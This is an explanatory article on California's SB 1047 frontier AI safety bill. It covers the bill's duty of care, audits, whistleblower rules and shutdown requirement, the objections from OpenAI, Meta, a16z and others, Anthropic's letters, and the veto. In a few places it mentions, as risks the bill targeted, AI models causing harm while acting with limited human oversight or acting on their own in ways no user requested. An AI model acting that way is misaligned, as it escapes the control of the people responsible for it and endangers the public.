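# Industry objections to a legal duty of care for frontier AI developers, and the veto of California's SB 1047

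## What did SB 1047 require of AI developers?

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. It would have required companies that train these models to take reasonable care to keep them from causing catastrophes, such as a biological attack or the sabotage of a power grid. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, called it a light-touch measure in his office's press release *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* and said it wrote into law what the largest AI companies had already promised voluntarily. Much of the industry disagreed, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

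Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. According to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, the Senate passed the bill 32–1 on May 21, the Assembly passed an amended version 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

Lawmakers amended the bill ten times before final passage, so a criticism from the spring or summer may concern wording that was no longer in the bill by September. Newsom had to decide on the enrolled text, the final wording that both houses approved (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024).

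### Duty of care and reasonable care

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. It underlies the law of negligence, which lets people sue for compensation when someone else's carelessness injures them. Most people have such duties in everyday life. Under Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 700. Basic Standard of Care* (2025), an instruction that California judges read to juries, drivers must keep a lookout for pedestrians and control their speed. Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1001. Basic Duty of Care* (2025), another of these instructions, requires anyone who controls a building to look for hazards in it and then fix them or warn visitors.

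Reasonable care is the standard for how much precaution is enough. Under the general jury instruction in Nakase Wade's *401. Basic Standard of Care*, jurors imagine a reasonably careful person in the defendant's position. Defendants are negligent if they did something that person would not have done, or failed to do something that person would have done. What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances, and the standard does not require preventing every accident. A driver who watches the road and keeps to a safe speed has met it even if a child runs out from behind a parked van and the car cannot stop in time.

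In an ordinary negligence case, the person suing must prove that the defendant was negligent, that the person suing was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024). Such a lawsuit follows harm, whereas SB 1047 tied negligence law's standard of reasonable care to tasks that a developer had to perform before any harm occurred. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), published two days before the veto, argued that AI developers already owed reasonable care under existing law and that the bill largely clarified what this meant for them. That is fair as far as the standard goes, but negligence law does not require the written plans, yearly audits and filings that the bill attached to it.

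### Which models and which harms

Training an AI model means adjusting its numerical parameters by running an enormous number of mathematical operations over data. The bill's requirements applied to developers of "covered models", models whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million. That cost included only computing power, not salaries or data, and was the developer's reasonable assessment based on average cloud prices when training began.

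A company could also come under the bill by fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further to change how it behaves. If the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, the result counted as a new covered model and the company as its developer.

Starting in 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have had to update the bill's two computing thresholds every year. It could not have changed the two dollar thresholds, which would only have risen with inflation. The bill would therefore not have covered a model trained from scratch for $60 million, however capable it was, unless the legislature changed the law.

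Most of the duties extended to "covered model derivatives", meaning copies of a covered model that were unmodified, combined with other software or altered in certain ways. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded cheap fine-tuning, the kind most people would do. The exclusion looks like a drafting error, because other clauses required developers to assess the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning, with no minimum cost. A court might well have declined to read the definition literally, because the California Legislature also directed that the act "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes".

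The harms that mattered were "critical harms", of four kinds:

1. Mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it.
3. Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a human would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.
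4. Other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill's definitions do not give a number for "mass casualties". A model also had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm, and "materially enabled" covers cases where a person commits the attack with significant help from the model.

The bill excluded three kinds of harm. The first was harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not have been in breach if its model repeated a chemistry textbook. The second was harm caused by a larger piece of software to which the model had not materially contributed. The third was harm that the developer had not caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing the model.

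### Before training

Before training began, a developer needed cybersecurity protections against theft and misuse of the model, including by sophisticated attackers, and the ability to promptly shut down the training run and any copies of the model it controlled.

The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, which was the bill's central requirement. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for the risk of critical harm, how the tests accounted for later modifications by others, what safeguards the developer would use, and under what conditions it would order a shutdown. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. Senior staff had to be responsible for compliance. The developer had to review the protocol every year and publish it, with redactions only for public safety, trade secrets and legally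 confidential information. The state attorney general could see the full version on request.

The bill let developers choose their own tests and safeguards, subject to the standard of care. The protections in a developer's written protocol had to, if they worked, satisfy its "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that "poses an unreasonable risk" of critical harm. A catch-all clause also required developers to "take reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures" against such risks, so following the protocol was necessary but might not have been enough.

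The enrolled text contains no definition of reasonable care. It gives a court four considerations, which it calls "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's protocol;
- how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it;
- whether the protocol was worse than, similar to or better than those of developers with comparably powerful models;
- the quality and rigour with which the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

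Lists of factors like this one are common in negligence law. The jury instruction on unsafe property, for example, has a list that starts with the property's location and how likely it was that someone would enter it. The comparison with other developers would have made the leading companies' practices part of the legal test. If the rest of the industry improved its testing, a company that did not would have found its own protocol harder to defend. Developers would also have had to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards.

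### Before release

A second set of duties applied before a developer made the model available to customers or the public, or used it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. A company would have had to complete them before using a new model to write its internal software, even if it had no plans to release the model.

The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep detailed enough records for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to implement safeguards and to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to the model.

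The bill also prohibited developers from using or releasing a covered model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This clause did not include the words "reasonable care." Read literally, the ban depended on how large the risk was, so a developer that had tested diligently but overlooked something might still have violated it. The text does not settle this, and a court could have held that a risk no careful developer would have spotted is not an unreasonable one.

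SB 1047 let a developer use or release a model on its own judgment, without an official's advance approval. Within 30 days of first use or release, the developer had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to include an assessment of the harms the model might reasonably cause and of the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them. A new statement was due every year while the model stayed in use.

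Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. These were events that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, and they could include the theft of a model's weights or a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested.

### Audits, whistleblowers and the Board of Frontier Models

The bill required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting January 1, 2026, to check its compliance. The auditor would see unredacted material and write a report listing any failures. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy.

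The whistleblower rules applied more broadly than the rest of the bill. A developer could not stop or punish employees for going to the attorney general or the state Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the safety rules or that *any* AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground applied even if the model was too small for the bill to cover or the employer had broken no law. "Employee" included corporate officers, contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on assessing these risks. Companies also had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give the person complaining monthly updates.

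The Board of Frontier Models was to have nine members. The governor would appoint five: a member of the open-source community, a member of the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Legislative leaders would appoint the other four. Members could hold no financial interest in a company the board regulated. The board's main power was to approve or reject what the Government Operations Agency had to write, which included the yearly threshold updates, binding rules for auditors and guidance on preventing unreasonable risks.

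A smaller provision required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. Another set out plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which depended on funding from the legislature.

### Who could sue, and for how much

The attorney general was to enforce the bill and could bring a civil case. The bill created no new right for members of the public to sue, though employees could ask a court to stop retaliation against them. It also left existing law in place, so someone injured by an AI model could still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

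The main civil penalty would have applied only to violations that occurred in 2026 or later and either caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or amounted to an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped its audit would not have owed this penalty if no harm had occurred or was imminent.

Brookings described the final bill as allowing the attorney general to sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already happened, a limit that lawmakers added in August. The enrolled bill's wording is less restrictive. The penalty clause does not mention critical harm, so a violation that led to a single death could in principle have triggered it. The bill lists court orders to stop a violation as a separate remedy and does not require harm for them. On a plain reading, which no court ever tested, the attorney general could have asked a judge to order a developer to follow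 its protocol before anything went wrong.

For a first violation, the maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For each later violation, it was 30%. A model right at the $100 million threshold would have faced at most $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. For a $1 billion training run, the limits were $100 million and $300 million. Neither the company's revenue nor the scale of the damage affected these limits. At the threshold, the maximum first penalty was 2% of the $500 million in damage that could make a cyberattack a critical harm.

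Besides penalties, the attorney general could seek monetary and punitive damages, and the bill capped neither. A developer could not use its terms of service to shift this liability onto customers. The court was to hold affiliated companies liable together if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability and the arrangement would have frustrated recovery.

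## Who opposed the bill, who backed it, and what did the amendments concede?

OpenAI, Google and Meta, three of the companies most likely to owe these duties, opposed the bill, as did large venture investors, trade associations and some prominent academics. Its supporters included two of the world's best-known AI researchers, former OpenAI employees and the three advocacy groups that sponsored it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was somewhere in between, and many of the August 2024 amendments followed its requests.

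### What the opponents wanted instead

OpenAI (2024) asked for federal rules instead of state ones. Google and Meta wanted the law to target people who exploit AI to do harm, not the companies that build it, according to ABC News' *California considers unique safety regulations for AI companies*. Meta, which lets anyone download its Llama models, also objected to the timing. Its executive Rob Sherman complained in a June letter of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

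The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) sent Wiener the most detailed objections. On August 2, before that month's amendments, a16z (2024) argued that federal law already made it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or launch large cyberattacks. The firm wanted the state to penalize bad conduct and not regulate model development.

*'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported that Y Combinator, a startup incubator, presented itself as the voice of "Little Tech" in a letter signed by more than 140 founders. Y Combinator asked for a "balanced approach" that would burden AI no more than earlier technologies. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) complained that neither firm had offered a realistic alternative. He had a point, since a16z's 14-page answer a month later still proposed no rule for developers.

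The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent on behalf of a coalition of trade groups, called for a national approach and pointed to the voluntary commitments that many members had made to the White House. NetChoice (2024), another trade group, urged a veto, arguing that the harms were "theoretical" and that no one had yet used a frontier model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but Wiener had never claimed otherwise, and he wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) that existing models were not capable of such harm and that the bill was about future ones.

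Academic opponents included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Google Brain founder Andrew Ng, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Goldman's *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024) listed all three among critics who wanted regulation to address how people use models. Ng's example was a ban on non-consensual deepfake pornography. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, wanted to protect American open-source models and predicted that Chinese ones would overtake them within a year if the bill passed. Caltech researchers argued in a letter opposing the bill that it demanded a virtually impossible degree of confidence in a model's safety.

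Open-source organizations were less uniformly hostile. In an August 8 letter, Mozilla (2024) and others praised CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster. In its later *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), Mozilla asked Newsom to pursue alternatives aimed at "concrete AI risks". Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, told Goldman that his company had long favored holding developers more accountable. He objected that the bill's drafters had pictured only large companies, although public bodies and coalitions of researchers also train models.

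Eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives also asked Newsom to veto the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that former Speaker Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, opposed it as well.

### Who backed it

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth organization Encode Justice sponsored the bill. The best-known endorsement came from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Lawrence Lessig is a law professor at Harvard.

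The four professors called the bill "the bare minimum". They pointed out that it required no license, let companies assess their own risks, and did not make them automatically liable for a catastrophe. Wiener had rejected stricter ideas before most of the industry campaign began. His open letter of May 20 lists three: licensing, automatic liability, and a right for any member of the public to sue.

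Ari Kagan, who spoke for one of the bill's sponsors, explained why supporters wanted to do more than punish misuse. At a town hall described in Transformer's *Wiener*, Kagan said that the attacks in question were already illegal, but that the law would not stop a terrorist group with a powerful enough model.

The most prominent supporter among laboratory employees was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI. He told The Markup that Microsoft had deployed an OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval in 2022, and that SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. It is doubtful that the bill would have prevented the deployment. According to Wiener's July letter, no publicly released model had yet used 10^26 training operations, so the bill's safety duties would probably not have covered a model from 2022. The broader whistleblower rules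 might have helped, but only if an employee had seen a risk of critical harm.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains large models, endorsed the bill in late August and called it a "tough call".

### Anthropic's two letters

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only with substantial changes. It objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement. Under the July text, the state could sue a developer for large penalties over inadequate precautions even if nobody had been hurt.

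Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It had spent several months writing its own safety policy, the first in the industry, with its chief executive closely involved. It still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It argued that state officials with no experience of building such models might do worse, and that developers would have to spend their effort on the wrong tests if officials chose badly. Anthropic therefore wanted to drop the Frontier Model Division, the new agency that would write guidance and review developers' certifications.

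In its place Anthropic proposed to judge developers mainly by outcomes:

1. Developers would have to write and publish a safety and security protocol, but the state would not decide what went into it.
2. Before any harm, the state could act against a developer that failed to adopt, publish or implement a protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk.
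3. After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if its protocol had fallen short of best practices or relevant standards in a way that materially contributed, even if someone else had misused the model.

Anthropic still supported a duty of care. It wrote that a court would rightly not blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's use of a laptop, because the maker cannot prevent it. AI developers can train a model to refuse, so in Anthropic's view they "owe a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic downstream uses" and to take reasonable measures against them, a duty few opponents of the bill would have accepted.

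Anthropic's case against officials dictating tests in such a young field is convincing, but it is weaker as a case for waiting. Anthropic saw an advantage in letting honest skeptics choose not to guard against risks they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". In a catastrophe, however, most of the harm falls on other people. Liability also deters less once the possible damage exceeds what a company could pay, because the company cannot lose more than it has.

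On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the earlier version and the company's own proposal. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, concluded that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but said the company was not certain. His statement falls short of an endorsement, though people have often described it as one.

Amodei saw three benefits in the bill. It would require companies to adopt a safety protocol and be honest about it, when nothing at the time stopped them from misleading the public. It would tie liability to the quality of the protocol, which would reward companies for writing good ones. And it would push companies to invest in the science of reducing risk as well as in making models more capable. He called the burden on a company like Anthropic "feasible".

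Amodei was still uneasy that the bill could be enforced before any harm occurred, through mandatory audits and through court orders sought by the attorney general. The audits concerned him because auditors would have to measure compliance with the bill's language on reasonable care. Lawmakers also had not adopted Anthropic's requests for narrower whistleblower protections and for 15 days, instead of 72 hours, to report safety incidents.

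In Anthropic's letter, Amodei also wrote that serious misuse might be one to three years away, and that detailed rules could start to make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices had settled. On that timetable, serious misuse could begin before anyone knew enough to write detailed rules against it.

### What the August amendments changed

Wiener announced the amendments on August 15. Most addressed complaints that companies had made in writing. Supporters accepted them with varying degrees of regret. Kagan, for example, told CalMatters (2024) that losing the Frontier Model Division weakened the bill, but still wanted it to pass.

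| Objection to the earlier text | Change | What supporters and analysts said of it |
|---|---|---|
| The state could seek penalties before any harm (Anthropic) | Civil penalties only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety; court orders still available | Brookings: "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill |
| A new agency would have broad, vague powers (Anthropic) | No Frontier Model Division; some of its work went to the Government Operations Agency and a Board of Frontier Models | Kagan: a weaker bill, but still worth passing |
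| Officers would sign risk statements under penalty of perjury (a16z, Y Combinator) | Civil liability for false statements, no criminal penalty | Brookings: perhaps little practical difference, since perjury convictions are rare |
| "Reasonable assurance" was undefined or unattainable (a16z, Caltech researchers) | "Reasonable care" | Brookings: probably less rigor in safety, more legal certainty |
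| Fine-tuning had no minimum cost (a16z) | Fine-tuning for less than $10 million no longer made a company a developer | Little or no loss; Wiener had always said he wanted to spare startups |
| The shutdown rule seemed to cover models already released (a16z, Li) | Only models that the developer controls | No loss; Wiener said he had never meant to cover them |

The first row lists the largest concession, which went further on penalties than Anthropic had requested. Anthropic had been willing to let the state act against a developer that failed to adopt or follow a protocol, even if no one was in danger.

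Wiener's amendments won over few of the bill's critics. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI said the changes were "more about optics than substance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the changes added flexibility and clarity but still saw "substantial problems". OpenAI sent its opposition letter six days after the amendments were announced. The California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill.

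### Did opponents misdescribe the bill?

Some opponents repeatedly misstated the bill's criminal penalties. The clearest case is Y Combinator's claim that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Perjury in California requires a person to state as true something they know is false, so an honest misjudgment about a model would not have qualified. In its August letter, a16z largely accepted this and made a better argument. It said that company officers would have to swear to estimates of uncertain risks, and that nervous lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, making the statements less useful.

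The claim that developers had to guarantee safety was also wrong. When the Caltech researchers wrote their letter, the bill specified that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", as Brookings pointed out. In its September request for a veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) still accused the final bill of demanding "unrealistic guarantees" and imposing liability "regardless of culpability", although the standard had by then changed to reasonable care, which is a test of culpability. The Chamber's best support would have been the separate ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but that ban did not require a guarantee either.

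The opponents had read the shutdown rule correctly. Li warned that it would destroy open-source AI, because developers cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Wiener had already assured Y Combinator and a16z in his July letter that a June amendment made it "crystal clear" that the rule did not apply to such copies. The amendment had made this clear for modified versions of a model, but another clause still referred to "a covered model" without excluding copies outside the developer's control. Lawmakers added that exclusion in August.

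Wiener also misdescribed the bill in his July letter to Y Combinator and a16z, writing that the attorney general could sue "if and only if" a developer had neglected its duties and a catastrophe had followed. The bill did not contain that limit at the time. Three weeks later Anthropic asked lawmakers to remove penalties that did not depend on harm, and in August Wiener announced their removal. Founders who relied on his letter would have thought the bill much milder than it was.

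### Who stood to gain?

The opponents had clear financial interests in AI. By its own account, a16z managed funds with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies. About half of the startups Y Combinator supported worked on AI. OpenAI, Google and Meta would have had to pay for the audits and any penalties. Li had co-founded a startup that a16z had invested in, and LeCun worked for Meta.

Critics also accused the bill's supporters of conflicts of interest. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, advised Musk's xAI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to the effective altruism movement, funded the center. Hendrycks gave up a stake worth about $20 million in another AI company after opponents called it a conflict of interest.

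Three of the largest developers lobbied against the bill, which weakens the broader suspicion that large developers wanted regulation to shut out smaller rivals. The suspicion fits Anthropic somewhat better. Anthropic already had a safety policy and told lawmakers that running it was a reasonable burden, so a legal requirement would have been easier for it to meet than for a rival starting from nothing. But Anthropic also asked lawmakers to weaken several duties that would have bound its competitors.

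None of this shows who was right about the bill, but it is a reason to give some extra weight to people with less at stake. They also disagreed, with Russell and Lessig supporting the bill and the Caltech researchers opposing it.

### Polls and the 2026 elections

Polls on the bill had opposite results depending on the question. The California Chamber of Commerce told respondents that SB 1047 would create a new state agency, that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following bureaucrats' orders, and that companies might leave the state. Given this description, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it. In a poll for the Center for AI Safety, 77% favored requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks.

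The most useful poll came from the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation, which agreed on the wording with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill. Californians supported the bill by 62% to 25%. That is a comfortable majority, but smaller than the "vast majority" that Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund claimed in a press release from Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. Most respondents probably didn't know the bill well, so even this result mostly measures their reaction to a short description.

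After the veto, both sides started funding political groups. In August 2025 a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums independently of candidates), with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a frontier AI safety bill. Meta set up its own committees, including one for California state races. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

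## Did the bill put new liability on developers and startups?

SB 1047 would have put new liability on the developers of the largest models and very little on startups. The two sides argued about this in three letters over six weeks. *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* reported that Y Combinator and its founders wrote to the chairs of two Assembly committees in June 2024. Wiener answered Y Combinator and a16z on July 1, and a16z replied to him on August 2. Lawmakers amended the bill between the second and third letters and again after the third, so some claims were true of one version but not the next.

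### What existing law already covered

Y Combinator wanted responsibility for misuse to rest "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. Wiener replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that anyone harmed by a model can already sue its developer, however small, under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. SB 1047 let only the attorney general sue, and only over the largest models, so Wiener called its liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow than existing law".

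Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied that existing liability was more limited than Wiener claimed. Most people use software under a contract with the company that made it, and the firm quoted a court decision on the rule barring negligence claims "for pure economic loss in deference to a contract".

The quotation comes from the California Supreme Court's decision in *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* Kwang Sheen had borrowed against a house, missed payments and asked the bank to change the terms of two loans. Sheen alleged that the bank never answered, and a later owner of the debt foreclosed on the house. The court held that negligence law did not require the bank to handle the requests carefully, because Sheen had lost only money and the claim arose from the mortgage contract. Andreessen Horowitz left out the end of the court's sentence, which limits this part of the rule to a contract "between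 litigating parties".

Most victims of a biological attack or a sabotaged power grid would have no contract with the developer for a court to defer to. Many would also be suing over deaths, injuries and property damage, and the economic loss rule does not bar those claims. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explained that the duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property "is not derived from contract". A company owes that duty to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk.

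The firm could have made a better argument by citing *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (Cuéllar, 2019). In 2015, an underground gas storage site near Los Angeles began leaking, about 15,000 people left their homes, and local businesses lost customers. Justice Cuéllar wrote for the California Supreme Court that the gas company had a duty to guard against physical injury and property damage, but not against lost income alone.

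Suppose a developer's carelessness lets someone use its model to black out a city. The family of a patient who dies when a ventilator stops could sue the developer for negligence, but a restaurant that only lost a week's trade generally could not. Much of the $500 million in damage that made a cyberattack a critical harm under SB 1047 might be financial loss like the restaurant's. The bill would have let the attorney general seek "monetary damages" without specifying whose losses counted or what kinds. A court might have read this to include losses that negligence law doesn't compensate, or it might have kept negligence law's limits.

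Wiener was right about existing law in principle, but his letter cites no case in which a court had held an AI developer liable. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* also says that no law shields software from tort claims, and that US attempts to pass laws assigning general liability to software developers have mostly faltered. A developer in 2024 could reasonably have considered a negligence suit a remote risk, much less likely than action under a new state enforcement regime.

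### What the bill would have added

Under the bill, a developer would have faced the attorney general's new powers, however narrow, in addition to every claim that injured people could already bring. Wiener compared the bill's liability with existing liability as if a developer would face only one of them.

The largest addition was that the state could seek penalties even if nobody was hurt. This power was in the July 3 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which Andreessen Horowitz was responding to, but the August amendments removed it. The firm pointed out that even strict product liability, which does not depend on carelessness, applies only to companies that sell or distribute a defective product. SB 1047 also applied to models that their developers never sold.

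The firm also warned that competitors could obtain confidential audit material through a public records request. The enrolled bill addressed this by exempting safety protocols and audit reports from the state's public records law.

Its most alarming prediction was that startups might suddenly lose a model they relied on "if the AG orders the developer to shut down". The attorney general would have had to ask a court for such an order. Under the July text, a court could order a shutdown or deletion only if the model had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The enrolled text lists "injunctive or declaratory relief" without that limit. The August amendments softened the bill's penalties, but the July text protected developers better against court orders.

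Andreessen Horowitz had named contracts as the main limit on existing liability. The bill banned using contracts to escape or shift liability for violating it, so it did expand liability, but only for those violations.

There is a good case for supplementing tort law. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. A company that studies a danger and records its findings may be creating evidence for a future plaintiff. Society depends heavily on developers to discover these risks, so Ramakrishnan wanted government bodies or neutral experts to examine them before any harm occurs. SB 1047's mandatory tests, records and audits were a modest step in that direction. Wiener undersold the bill by presenting its liability as a smaller version of what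 already existed.

### Would startups have been developers under the bill?

Wiener told the two firms that the bill did not cover startups because it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz called that limit "largely meaningless" and wrote that the training costs of even early-stage AI startups "routinely exceed" it. It cited as evidence the many startups that had raised well over $100 million from investors.

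Raising $100 million is different from spending it on computing power for one model, which is what the limit measured. Figures from another opponent also make "routinely" hard to believe. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) wrote that more than 4,200 Californian AI startups had raised $159 billion since 2020, an average of about $38 million each for all their expenses. A few startups could have afforded a covered model, and the bill would have applied to them, but a company able to spend $100 million on one training run seems large enough to write a safety plan.

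The firm had a stronger argument about fine-tuning, for which the July text set no minimum cost. But as Brookings pointed out, the firm misread the definition of "developer" when it claimed that "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way" would be subject to the law. It based that claim on the lack of a minimum in the definition of "covered model derivatives". The words about derivatives made the original developer responsible for modified copies, without making everyone who modified a copy a developer.

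Finally, the firm argued that technical progress would gradually bring startups over the thresholds. It cited an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group, that the computing power used to train AI models was growing by a factor of 4.1 each year. At that rate, a company whose largest model took 10^24 operations to train in 2024 would reach 10^26 in a little over three years. The firm compared the thresholds to 1990s export controls on "supercomputers", which it said would cover today's smartphones.

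That is a good argument against a rule based on computing power alone, but the bill also set a minimum training cost of $100 million. Once 10^26 operations cost less than that, the bill would not have covered a company that used them to train a model. Lawmakers had added the minimum cost for this reason, according to Brookings.

Andreessen Horowitz also counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. This was the wrong threshold because it applied to fine-tuning, and these three were trained from scratch.

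The firm's prediction about falling prices was sound for fine-tuning under the July text. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, as the bill's two main limits imply, a startup that spent $2 million fine-tuning a covered model would have used 2 × 10^24 operations. That is one fifteenth of the fine-tuning threshold, so the startup would not have been a developer under either version and would not have needed a safety protocol, an auditor or a statement of compliance.

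If the price of computing power fell to a fifteenth of that level, the same $2 million would buy 3 × 10^25 operations, and under the July text the startup would have had the duties of a frontier developer. The August amendments fixed this by adding the $10 million floor. The table uses the bill's initial thresholds, although the state could have changed the two computing limits from 2027.

| What the startup does | Operations | July 3 text | Enrolled text |
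|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes a covered model for $2 million | 2 × 10^24 | Not a developer | Not a developer |
| Does the same after prices fall to a fifteenth | 3 × 10^25 | Developer | Not a developer |
| Fine-tunes a covered model for $30 million at the original price | 3 × 10^25 | Developer | Developer |
| Trains a new model for $60 million after prices halve | 1.2 × 10^26 | Not a developer | Not a developer |

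In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi told companies that were below the dollar limits and did not rent out very large computing clusters that "this law does not apply to you, at all", apart from some whistleblower protections. A startup with a $2 million budget would still have owed ordinary reasonable care under negligence law, as it already did.

### How the bill could have affected startups indirectly

Startups that the bill did not cover might still have depended on covered developers. Those developers would have had to consider what other people might do with modified copies of their models, so a cautious one could have restricted fine-tuning, turned away some customers or delayed a release. For startups, this was probably a bigger worry than court-ordered shutdowns. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, argued that the bill would limit startups' access to advanced models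 and make startups more reliant on proprietary ones. The risk was plausible, though the coalition did not estimate its size in its statement.

The July text would have required developers who sold access to a covered model to publish a uniform price schedule, and would have barred them from unlawful discrimination or anticompetitive conduct in setting prices and access. The enrolled text omits that section, which might have helped startups buy access on fair terms. Startups did gain a dollar floor for fine-tuning over the summer.

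Developers could also have passed the cost of audits, testing and lawyers on to their customers, though prices would probably have risen only slightly. As Wiener noted, the large laboratories had already promised to do safety testing, so part of the expense existed without the bill. The cost of an audit also rises little as a developer adds customers. A developer with $1 billion in annual revenue could have recovered a hypothetical compliance cost of $10 million a year by raising prices 1%.

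Andreessen Horowitz argued that compliance would favor large companies, which have "armies of lawyers", over startups that must hire outside counsel. It cited an article about OpenAI's possible $5 billion loss in 2024 to show that even well-funded startups have little money left for lawyers, but OpenAI's losses are weak evidence about the typical startup. Companies below the thresholds would not have had to prepare a certification and might have gained an advantage over larger rivals.

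The argument is stronger for a company about to train its first covered model. The same hypothetical $10 million expense would be 10% of the cost of a $100 million training run but only 1% of the cost of a $1 billion run. A newcomer would have felt the expense more than Google, and would have faced it all at once when it crossed the threshold.

### Could founders have gone to prison?

Y Combinator's letter warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener answered that this was "not a bill that's going to send anyone to prison". That was also a little too strong, since under the bill's text until August, an officer who deliberately lied to the state could have faced a criminal charge.

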